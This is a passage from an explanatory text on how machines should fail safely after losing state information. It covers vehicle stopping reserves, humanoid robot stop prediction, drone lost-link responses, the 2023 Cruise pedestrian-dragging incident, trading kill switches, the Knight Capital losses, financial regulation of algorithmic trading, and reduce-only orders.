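The first line rules out a car that reaches the hard shoulder by cutting across an occupied lane, and the second rules out one that reaches the shoulder but then rolls back into traffic.

This definition is too permissive for an agent that has lost state information. It assumes that M is control invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the machine there. A hovering drone meets this requirement as long as its motors, sensors and battery last, whereas the fallen signal arm needs no policy. The definition also assumes that the fault has been detected, and it doesn't require that the machine can still locate M. Because K may be any finite number, the designer has to build limits on time and energy into S.

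There are also states from which no command can prevent failure. Zheng and colleagues call them the inevitable failure set. A fallback that starts inside this set is too late, which can happen when a fault is detected slowly. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, about 72 km/h, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it can avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead if it brakes immediately. If it takes half a second to detect that its forward sensor has failed, it travels 10 metres before braking and has only 20 metres left in which to stop.

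### Keeping a stop in reserve

A car can stay out of the inevitable failure set by never driving without a verified way to stop. In each planning cycle, the planner plans the next short stretch of driving and adds a braking manoeuvre to a standstill. It then checks the whole trajectory against every movement that its model allows other road users to make. If the trajectory passes, the car drives the short stretch while the planner prepares the next one. If the new trajectory fails the check, or the planner does not finish in time, the car performs the braking manoeuvre from the last trajectory that passed. A car that starts with a verified stop therefore has one in every later cycle, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

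The rule limits the car's speed. Suppose that a cycle lasts 0.2 seconds, the car can count on braking at 5 metres per second squared, and nothing is moving nearby. At speed v, with d metres of road known to be clear, it needs

0.2v + v²/10 ≤ d.

At 15 metres a second (54 km/h), the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. If a blind bend cuts the visible road to 10 metres, the car must already have slowed to about 9 metres a second.

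Early versions of the idea required a set of states from which the car could stay safe for ever, and computing that set takes too long to do on the road. Zheng and colleagues credit Pek and Althoff with making the idea practical. In 2018 Pek and Althoff found a way to compute a smaller, conservative version of the set while the car is driving. In 2021 they showed how to check only that a trajectory to a safe state exists within a limited time, using a type of optimisation that computers can solve quickly. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou applied the same principle in 2024 to a small drone in unknown surroundings. The drone flies a trajectory only if it will still have a certified backup manoeuvre.

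The method suits state loss because the planner does most of the checking before the loss, while its information is still good. If the cameras and lidar fail, the car already has a safe path in memory. To follow it, the car must still measure its own motion. In 2020, Jonasson and colleagues tested a "Blind Safe Stop" for power failures that disable all external positioning. It relies only on wheel-speed sensors and a sensor on the steering pinion, which shows how far the wheels are turned.

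Small errors add up in a blind stop. A heading error of one degree moves the car 0.7 metres sideways over 40 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a blind stop is reasonable over tens of metres but not over hundreds.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking deceleration. If ice reduces it from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 15 metres a second rises from 22.5 to 56 metres, and the stored manoeuvre no longer fits the road the planner checked. The proofs also assume that other drivers behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision if other drivers behave differently.

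### Learning from which states a robot can stop

A short formula gives the stopping distance of a car on a dry road, but no such formula exists for a humanoid robot, whose stop depends on dozens of joints and on the contact between its feet and the floor. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict, from the robot's current state, whether an emergency stop would succeed.

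Sun and colleagues used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, on a single task in which it takes an object from a conveyor cart, walks to another place and puts the object down. Its emergency stop keeps the power on while a separate controller brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a standard position. The researchers define the stoppability of a state as the probability that this controller reaches the stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. Unlike the general definition of a fail-safe policy, this one has a deadline and allows for chance. It also applies only to this stopping controller, so a state that counts as unstoppable might be safe with a better one.

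To label a state, they loaded it into a simulator, triggered the stop and recorded the result. When they sampled states evenly over the task, the stop failed in about 28% of them. Most failures were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something on the way to the standard position, because the stopping controller had learned to restore the posture without accounting for the surroundings. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. An operator who pressed the button after seeing something go wrong at the conveyor could therefore have caused a collision.

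The network learns little from states in which stopping is easy. The training method, PRISM, starts with three recordings of the task and adds three more each round. In each round it samples most densely from the kinds of states the current network predicts badly. The table compares PRISM with even sampling. The last two columns give the share of each kind of state that the network classified correctly.

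| Test and training method | Recordings | Labelled states | Stoppable states | Unstoppable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
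| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With about the same number of labelled states, PRISM missed 12% of the unstoppable states in simulation, compared with 22% for even sampling. Even sampling did slightly better than PRISM when it had over 70% more data. PRISM therefore reduces the number of labelled states needed, but does not raise the accuracy that the network can eventually reach.

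The results for the real robot come from five recordings that the network had not seen. The states came from the physical robot, but the stops took place in the simulator, so the results are more limited than "real robot" suggests. The network also classed 30% of the stoppable states as unstoppable. If it triggered a stop each time it classed a state as unstoppable, the robot would rarely finish its task. Connecting the network to the robot's switching logic remains future work.

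Sun and colleagues can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the decision threshold. In a separate simulated test, the strictest setting caught 99.38% of unstoppable states but correctly passed only 62% of stoppable ones. A middle setting classified about 94% of each correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, one of the safety integrity levels that industry uses to grade protective systems. This claim is too strong, because the standard behind those levels also sets requirements for hardware and the development process, and the 99% comes from a simulator whose physics the network had already learned.

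In the test of changed physics, varying the damping of the joints or the strength of the motor control made almost no difference, but the network became less reliable when the simulated floor had more grip than in training. The share of unstoppable states it identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, and its input would not necessarily show that the floor had changed. Stopping also became more dangerous, because the feet no longer slipped slightly as the robot slowed, so its forward motion tipped it over instead. The share of states from which the stop failed rose from about 30% to 37%.

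### When a command does not arrive: zero or hold

A stop can also begin at the motor end of the control loop, when the controller is working well but the network loses some of its commands to the motor. In each interval without a new command, the motor can apply no force, which engineers call zeroing, or repeat the last command it received, which they call holding.

Take a machine whose state x should be 0 and which moves away from 0 by itself. In each step its next state x' is

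x' = 1.2x + u,

where u is the command. If x is 10, the controller sends u = −12 and the next state is 1.2 × 10 − 12 = 0. Now suppose that the following command is lost. Zeroing leaves the state at 0. Holding applies −12 again and moves it to −12, and if one more command is lost, the state reaches −26.4.

Now add a constant push of 5, such as the weight of a load:

x' = 1.2x + u + 5.

With x at 0, the controller sends u = −5 in every step to balance the push. If the commands stop, holding the last command keeps the state at 0. Zeroing the command, which was right for the first machine, is wrong here because it lets the state move to 5 and then to 1.2 × 5 + 5 = 11.

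For any state, one command would bring the next state to 0. If the machine applies a different command, the next state is off from 0 by the difference between the two. Holding the last command is better than dropping to zero when the command now needed is closer to the last command than to zero. In the first example the machine needed 0 after a command of −12, so zero was better. In the second it needed −5 after −5, so holding was better. A motor that receives nothing can't make this comparison, because it doesn't have the state or the size of the push. The designer has to choose in advance, based on whether the machine's commands are mostly brief corrections or mostly steady support against a load.

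Luca Schenato compared the two rules over long periods of random losses in *To Zero or to Hold Control Inputs with Lossy Links?* (2009). He gave each rule its best controller setting and measured average squared error together with control effort. Neither rule was better in general, even for machines with a single state variable.

The controller can improve on both by sending a short list of future commands with each message. In the first example the list would be −12, 0, 0, and in the second −5, −5, −5, and the state would stay at 0 in both. Like the reserve stopping manoeuvre, the list stores a decision made while information was available, but it works only as well as the controller's forecast. If an unexpected steady push of 1 acts on the first machine, ten lost commands in a row take the state from 0 to about 26.

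### Drones that lose their control link

Neither rule is enough for a long interruption. If a drone with several rotors loses its radio link, for example, zeroing the motors makes it fall, while holding the pilot's last command may send it away at full speed. One improvement is to limit the held command. Zheng and colleagues describe a system by Singletary and others (2022) that keeps following the pilot's last known commands after the link fails, but changes them only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside a set boundary.

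Most drones have a separate response for a lost link. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, let the operator choose the response before the flight. The main options are to hover, land on the spot or return to the launch point. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it circles.

| Response | What the drone needs | How long the result lasts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
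| Hover | Its position and height | Until the battery runs low | The link does not come back in time |
| Land | Its height, and a clear surface below | Indefinitely once it is down | It comes down on water, a road or people |
| Return | Its position, the launch point, a clear route and enough battery | Indefinitely once it has landed | An obstacle, a headwind or a false position |

Hovering requires little and gives the link time to recover, but it only postpones the decision. Landing is the quickest way to reach a state that lasts without further action, though the drone may have no information about the ground below it. Returning home usually takes the drone to the best place, but it requires the most information. Suppose a drone is 2 kilometres from home, flies at 10 metres a second and has six minutes of battery left. It gets home in 3 minutes 20 seconds in still air, but against a headwind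 of 6 metres a second it needs more than 8 minutes and comes down on the way.

Operators can combine the options so that a drone hovers for a few seconds, then returns, and lands if it cannot determine its position. This works because a lost link by itself cuts off the pilot's information about the drone's state but does not affect the drone's ability to determine its own position. However, a jammer may block the control link and the satellite signal together, and the drone then loses the position data it needs to hover or return. A spoofed position is worse, because a drone that accepts it will fly to the wrong place. Operators therefore have to allow for the causes of a lost link, as well as the loss itself, when they choose the drone's response before take-off.

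### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about 6 metres along the road while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The car belonged to Cruise, which was largely owned by General Motors. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The account below is based on the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, and on Koopman's timeline, which draws on both reports. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company in the best possible light, because Exponent's is partly redacted and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators.

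The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. In that time the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, and its driver later fled.

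For almost two seconds before that impact, the Cruise car's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan had been consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility. After the impact it tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later. It hit her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel ran over her.

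The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. It could have stayed there indefinitely, but about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over to the side of the road. Its collision detection system had classified the crash as a side impact, partly because the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar just before contact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent's report found that the car moved on because its software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and was mistaken about the car's location.

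The car dragged her at up to 12 km/h. One front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion, and the wheel slip eventually triggered a degraded mode in which the car slowed to its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The software detected that the car was not moving normally but never identified the reason. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person.

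Exponent found no hardware or software fault, much as investigators of the Mars Polar Lander found no failed component. The fallback manoeuvre did what its designers intended for a different kind of crash. The car needed information about the woman's position to move safely, but not to stay where it was. Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be under it.

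Koopman also argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a crash. Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and its operators saw the car already pulling over. A pause of a few seconds would have let them see the video before the car moved. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may explain why the designers did not include one. If so, they reduced delays for other drivers by accepting a risk to anyone lying near the car. A rule never to move after a crash would also be risky, since the car might be standing on a level crossing or in a fast lane. A car with a reliable position could treat those places as exceptions, but Cruise's car had its own location wrong.

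The company also had incomplete information about the crash. At 12:16 a.m., its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. They did not yet know that the car had dragged her, although a contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood. An engineer told the wider company about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise briefed officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but poor internet connections disrupted several of them, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead.

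California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In Cruise's description, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the defect was that after some collisions a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

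## Halting an automated trader

When a trading program stops sending messages, it still holds its positions, and its open orders can still be filled. People often call the control that stops such a program a "kill switch", but they use the term for three different actions.

| Act | What the trader needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: send no new orders | Nothing | All positions, and waiting orders that can still fill |
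| Cancel unexecuted orders | A route to the exchange | All positions, including those from orders that filled before the cancellation arrived |
| Close positions | A route to the exchange, the true position and a buyer or seller at a tolerable price | No position, or a new one if the trader had the wrong figure |

Suppose an agent holds 10 contracts bought at 100 and has two orders waiting at the exchange. One buys 5 more contracts if the price falls to 98. The other is a stop order, which limits the loss by becoming an order to sell 10 contracts if the price falls to 95.

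If the agent halts and the price drops to 97, the exchange fills the buy order and the agent holds 15 contracts, although it has sent no new orders. If it cancels both orders, the position stays at 10 but nothing limits the loss. If it sells its 10 contracts and leaves both orders in place, a later fall to 95 causes the exchange to fill the buy order for 5 and then the sell order for 10, leaving the agent short 5 contracts when it meant to hold none.

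The sequence of steps therefore matters. A careful program stops sending orders, cancels those still outstanding, waits for the exchange to confirm each cancellation, and then reads its position from the exchange's record. Closing any of that position is a separate decision, and the program has the information to make it only after these steps.

### Orders that fill while the cancellation is on its way

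A cancellation takes time to reach the exchange, and the order can fill in the meantime. If an agent holding 10 contracts tries to cancel a bid for 5 more, and a seller accepts the bid 10 milliseconds later, the cancellation and the fill notice cross in transit. The exchange rejects the cancellation because there is nothing left to cancel. If the agent removed the order from its ledger when it sent the request, the ledger now shows 10 contracts, while the exchange's record shows 15.

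The risk depends on how busy the market is. If fills arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that an order fills during a delay of τ seconds is

1 − e^(−λτ).

Suppose an automated trader has 200 waiting orders and a 50-millisecond delay in cancelling them. In a calm market, where each order would wait ten minutes on average to be filled, the expected number of fills during the delay is about 0.02. In a fast market, where the average wait is half a second, it is about 19. These fills also tend to be on the same side, since a falling price reaches the buy orders but not the sell orders. A trader that cancels all its orders because the market is falling may therefore buy much more before the cancellations take effect.

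A cancellation can miss an order that is still in transit. In the running example, the agent sent "sell 10" just before the connection dropped. If it reconnects by a backup route and sends "cancel all", the cancellation can reach the exchange before the sale, which then arrives and fills. If the exchange refuses old requests, as Binance does, the agent can wait until the age limit has passed and cancel again. By then the delayed order has either reached the exchange or become too old to accept.

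### Timers that run at the exchange

An agent that loses its connection cannot cancel its open orders, so many exchanges offer to cancel them automatically. The exchange runs a watchdog timer for the trader and cancels the orders when the timer runs out.

With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange monitors the trader's session, the logged-in connection that carries its orders. Each message on the session resets a timer, and a trader with no orders to send resets it with heartbeats. If the agent's program crashes, its computer usually closes the connection, and the exchange can cancel the orders at once. If a cable breaks, no closing message arrives, and the exchange cancels them only after the agreed period of silence. As with any heartbeat, the signal can continue after the trading strategy has hung.

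A countdown timer, which some crypto exchanges call a dead man's switch, avoids this weakness because only a specific request resets it. The agent might ask the exchange to cancel its orders in 60 seconds and repeat the request every 15 seconds. The designer can have the agent renew the timer only after checking that its prices are fresh and that its ledger matches the exchange's record. An agent that loses track of its state then stops renewing, and the exchange cancels its orders when the countdown ends, even if the connection still works.

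With these settings, the orders stay in the market unattended for 45 to 60 seconds after a failure. A shorter countdown reduces that time but causes more false alarms. If 1% of renewals fail, independently of one another, a 60-second countdown expires by mistake about twice a year, because three renewals in a row have to fail. A 30-second countdown renewed at the same interval expires after a single failure, or about 58 times a day. Real failures cluster, so the 60-second countdown would expire by mistake more often than this estimate.

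The exchange and the trader's settings determine which orders stay open. Cancel-on-disconnect often covers only orders from the session that disconnected, so orders from a second session stay open. Some exchanges also exempt good-till-cancelled orders, because these are meant to outlast a session. A countdown may cover only one market, so an agent that trades five contracts would need five timers.

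The exchange is the right place for the timer because it holds the authoritative list of waiting orders. It can cancel them all without a list from the agent or a working connection to it. An order can still fill just before the timer expires, but the exchange's record shows whether it did. When the agent reconnects, it has to read that record, since it can't tell from its own clock whether the exchange cancelled its orders.

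Retail customers are less protected because their agents usually reach the exchange through a broker, whose session may stay connected while a customer's agent is down. The exchange then detects no disconnection, so the broker would have to run the timer.

### When cancelling removes protection

The main objection to automatic cancellation is that it can remove the orders that keep a position safe. In the example above, the stop order at 95 is most valuable when the agent is offline, because it works without the agent. If the exchange cancels it along with the trader's other orders and the price falls to 85, the trader loses three times as much as planned.

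One option is to exempt protective orders, for example by sending them through a separate session that no timer covers. But a surviving stop may no longer have a position to protect. If "sell 10" went through before the connection dropped, the agent has no position left, and a stop that triggers later opens a short position of 10 contracts. Making the stop reduce-only prevents this, because the exchange then accepts it only to the extent that it shrinks the position in the exchange's own record. Even then, a stop limits the loss only roughly, since the price can jump from 96 to 90 without trading in between.

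Hedges are harder to exempt. Suppose an agent has bought 10 contracts of one type of oil and has an order waiting to sell 10 of a similar type. The exchange has no record that the order is the other half of a hedge, and the two types may trade on different exchanges. If the exchange cancels the order, the agent is left holding the first 10 contracts unhedged. The designer can add a simple fallback program, with its own connection, that either completes the hedge or alerts a person.

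Whether an automated trader should cancel all its orders depends on what they are for. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, should cancel them all, because it may have hundreds of waiting orders whose prices go stale within seconds, and few or none of them protect a position. A trader with one position and one stop should keep the stop if it is reduce-only.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

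An exchange-side timer acts when a trader stops sending messages, so it offers no protection against a trader that stays connected and keeps sending wrong orders. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million this way through 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

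Knight's router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could still send child orders but could not detect that they had been filled.

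In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, which acted as if nothing had filled. The router had lost state even though no connection had broken and the exchanges had a correct record of every trade.

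The router turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. When it stopped, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight lost more than the $350 million difference because the two positions were in different stocks, so they did not reliably offset each other, and because its own orders had moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight had probably pushed up the prices of shares it later had to sell and pushed down the prices of shares it had to buy back.

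Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, the unexplained trades began to accumulate in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account's balance in effect measured how far the router's information differed from reality. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate and all gone into this account, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

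Senior staff noticed the account filling up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or give automatic warnings. Under heavy volume it also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports, so the staff too were working from stale data.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers on which it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so further customer orders activated it there as well. The crew of the Airbus A321 from Bilbao also began by switching off equipment belonging to the one sensor that worked. Knight's staff had less reason to experiment because, unlike an aircraft in flight, the router could stop.

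Knight could have decided to halt the router once it saw that far more shares were being sent to the market than customers had ordered, without finding the missing server or understanding Power Peg. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the router's orders with customers' orders, and no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. It also found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Cancelling waiting orders would have helped less than a halt because so many orders had already filled. Neither step would have removed the $6.65 billion of positions that Knight held at the end.

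Knight had received a warning in October 2011, ten months before the events of August 2012. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to set prices when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system concerned and added a step to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could detect stale data. It paid a $12 million penalty for the August 2012 events, much less than its trading loss.

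### Kill functions in European and US rules

European rules treat cancelling orders separately from dealing with positions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and the details here follow the UK version as of February 2026.

Article 12 defines "kill functionality" as the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure, on any or all of the venues where it trades. The article does not mention positions. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that record, it could not stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

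Article 14, on business continuity, covers positions. It requires a firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm where appropriate, and separate arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must also plan for the loss or alteration of critical data, test its plans every year, and be able to shut down "without creating disorderly trading conditions".

This last requirement can conflict with immediate cancellation. If one firm supplies most of the offers to buy a thinly traded share and withdraws them all at once, the next seller may get a much lower price. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its orders but leaves it to decide when to do so, and Article 14 requires it to have a policy for this. Writing the policy in advance gives the firm's technicians guidance, which Knight's technicians did not have.

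Article 15 deals more directly with a program like Knight's router. It requires a firm to disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm must also count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends it. Knight's position limits did not include outstanding orders. Counting them is sensible for an agent that doesn't know whether its orders have filled. Suppose the agent holds 10 contracts, has a limit of 20 and keeps sending "buy 5" because no confirmation arrives. It can send the order indefinitely if only confirmed trades count, but the limit blocks the third order if each one counts as though it had filled.

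The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and used against Knight, concentrates on stopping bad orders before they reach the market. A broker with direct access to an exchange needs controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

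Both sets of rules apply to firms, not to customers who connect their own agents to a brokerage account. A customer's agent is subject to the broker's limits, but these protect the broker's capital and the market, so the agent can lose all the money in a small account without reaching them.

### Stopping a whole market

Officials at the Bank of England have considered kill switches for single firms and for whole markets. In a speech in May 2024, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave his personal view in favour of switches for single firms. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes him as saying that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and external human oversight, "including a kill switch", and that the manager is responsible for any harm.

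In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor warned that AI agents that respond in the same way to the same events could make a market fall faster (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, or market-wide kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* emphasised the kill switches, but the speech raises them as one of several questions for research. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them herd.

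An exchange can trigger a market-wide halt based on prices, which it observes directly, without identifying which agent has lost track of its state. But the halt stops everyone, including traders who need to complete a hedge or reduce a position, and all of them still hold their positions when trading resumes. It would probably not have stopped Knight, because Knight's orders distorted particular stocks and were spread almost evenly between buying and selling.

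Kill switches at separate firms can also harm the market if they trigger together. If many agents depend on the same price feed and each cancels its orders when the feed goes stale, a single failure removes many of the market's buy and sell orders at once, even though every agent works as its designer intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar concern from the Bank's November assessment, that automated decisions could strain the financial system even when each AI system is working as intended. A firm's own shutdown test would not reveal this problem because it covers only that firm.

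The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, spoke again about control on 30 September. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes him as saying that testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is more specific than Bailey's own words. A point of intervention could be a halt in trading, a broker's block on one agent or a control on the AI model itself. British MPs had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly.

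As of November, the Bank of England had not proposed a market-wide switch in the summary of its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank notes there that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The committee responsible for the report wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give to agents, and considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. In a survey that Business Quarter cites, 46% of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

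There is also no settled view on who would operate a kill switch. Hall wanted a person outside the algorithm to have one, but Breeden doubts that firms can keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. The two positions are compatible if a person sets the limits in advance and software enforces them. At Knight, the orders continued for 45 minutes even though people were watching from the market's opening.

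## Forced closure of positions

Forced closure, also called flattening, means trading out of all open positions without waiting for the strategy's normal exit. The argument for doing this after state loss is that an open position can lose money, an agent that has lost track of the true state can't manage it, and closing it removes the risk.

However, the owner may want the risk of an open position. A saver who plans to hold shares for ten years loses nothing if the agent has no data for an afternoon. Closing a position may also fail to remove the risk. A railway signal returns to "stop" by gravity, but a trader can close a position only by making another trade, which requires a known position, a working market and an acceptable price. If the position is half of a hedge, closing it adds risk.

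### Selling again without knowing the position

In the running example, the agent held 10 contracts, sent "sell 10" and lost its connection before any reply arrived. Suppose it can now send orders to the exchange again but still doesn't know what happened to the first one. Let p be the probability that the first order filled in full.

| Action | Position if the first order filled | Position if it was lost | Expected size of the position |
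|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Long 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Sell 10 again | Short 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Sell 5 | Short 5 | Long 5 | 5 |
| Sell 10, reduce-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a sell order gets no reply, selling again leaves a smaller expected position than doing nothing only if p, the probability that the first order filled, is below one half. A missing reply is poor evidence that p is that low. For example, the order may well have filled after Binance's "Unknown error" message. If 80 of an agent's last 100 unanswered orders had filled, according to its logs, selling 10 contracts again would leave an expected position of 8 contracts, and doing nothing would leave 2. The rule also covers partial fills if p is the average fraction filled.

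Selling 5 is never the best choice by this measure, but it limits the error to 5 contracts in either direction. A designer who considers one error of 10 contracts worse than two errors of 5 could minimise the expected square of the position instead. The best amount to sell is then 10(1 − p), or 2 contracts when p is 0.8.

These are all guesses, and an agent that can send an order can usually ask the exchange for its position first. Guessing makes sense only when queries fail, or when they return old data and the agent can't wait for newer data.

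### Reduce-only orders

With a reduce-only order, the agent doesn't have to guess whether an earlier order filled, because the exchange checks the new order against its own record of the position. A reduce-only "sell 10" closes the position if the first "sell 10" was lost, and has no effect if the first one filled, because there is nothing left to reduce.

This fails if the original sale is an ordinary order that gets delayed in the network and arrives after the reduce-only sale. The reduce-only sale closes the 10 contracts, and then the original opens a short position of 10. If the agent also marked the original as reduce-only, the position ends at 0 whichever order arrives first. Designers should therefore mark every exit order as reduce-only, including those sent outside emergencies.

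Deribit, a crypto derivatives exchange, gives an example of how it keeps reduce-only orders within the size of the position. A trader holds 10,000 contracts and has two reduce-only orders to sell 5,000 each, at $4,050 and $4,100. When the trader adds a third, to sell 8,000 at $4,000, the exchange cuts the $4,050 order to 2,000 and cancels the $4,100 order, because the lowest-priced order will fill first and the total must not exceed 10,000. For a stop order, Deribit makes this adjustment when the stop triggers. It also offers a command that closes a position without the trader stating its size.

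Exchanges reject reduce-only orders for different reasons, so an agent can't treat every rejection as proof that it has no open position. Bequant's *Reduce only orders* says that its system rejects these orders when no position is open. BTSE's *How to Reduce / Close a Position Properly* describes a case in which the whole position may still be open, but the exchange rejects the order because an ordinary order already waiting there would bring the position to zero. The waiting order may be far from the current price and may never fill, so the agent has to cancel it before it can close the position.

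The reduce-only option isn't available everywhere. Bequant offers it only as a type of limit order, and only for margin and futures trading. WhiteBIT restricts it to the same markets and to advanced order types (*What is the Reduce-only order parameter?*). CoinEx customers can't select it themselves, because the exchange applies it automatically when they close a position from the positions page (*What Is a Reduce-Only Order?*).

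Where available, a reduce-only order only prevents the agent from trading more than the account's open position. A limit order may still not fill, and a market order may fill at a very bad price. The exchange also checks the account's total position, not each program's share of it. Suppose the agent's 10 contracts share an account with 5 that belong to another program. If the agent's first "sell 10" order filled, the account still holds 5, and a second, reduce-only "sell 10" order will sell those as well.

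### Positions that protect each other

A reduce-only order can still break a hedge, because the exchange has no record of which positions offset each other.

The order of closing can matter a great deal with options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and its seller takes the loss if the share falls below that price. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, give the example of a trader who sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 for protection, for a net $1 a share. Each contract covers 100 shares, so the most the trader can lose is $400. Without the protective put, the possible loss is $9,900.

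If a program closes this account's positions by selling the $95 put first, and then loses its connection, it has multiplied the maximum loss by about 25. It should buy back the $100 put first. Sorting positions alphabetically or by size won't give that order, so the designer has to record which positions belong together. This now concerns retail customers too. Wang and Saxena note that in July 2026 Robinhood opened options trading to agents for all its US customers.

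### When closing is worth its cost

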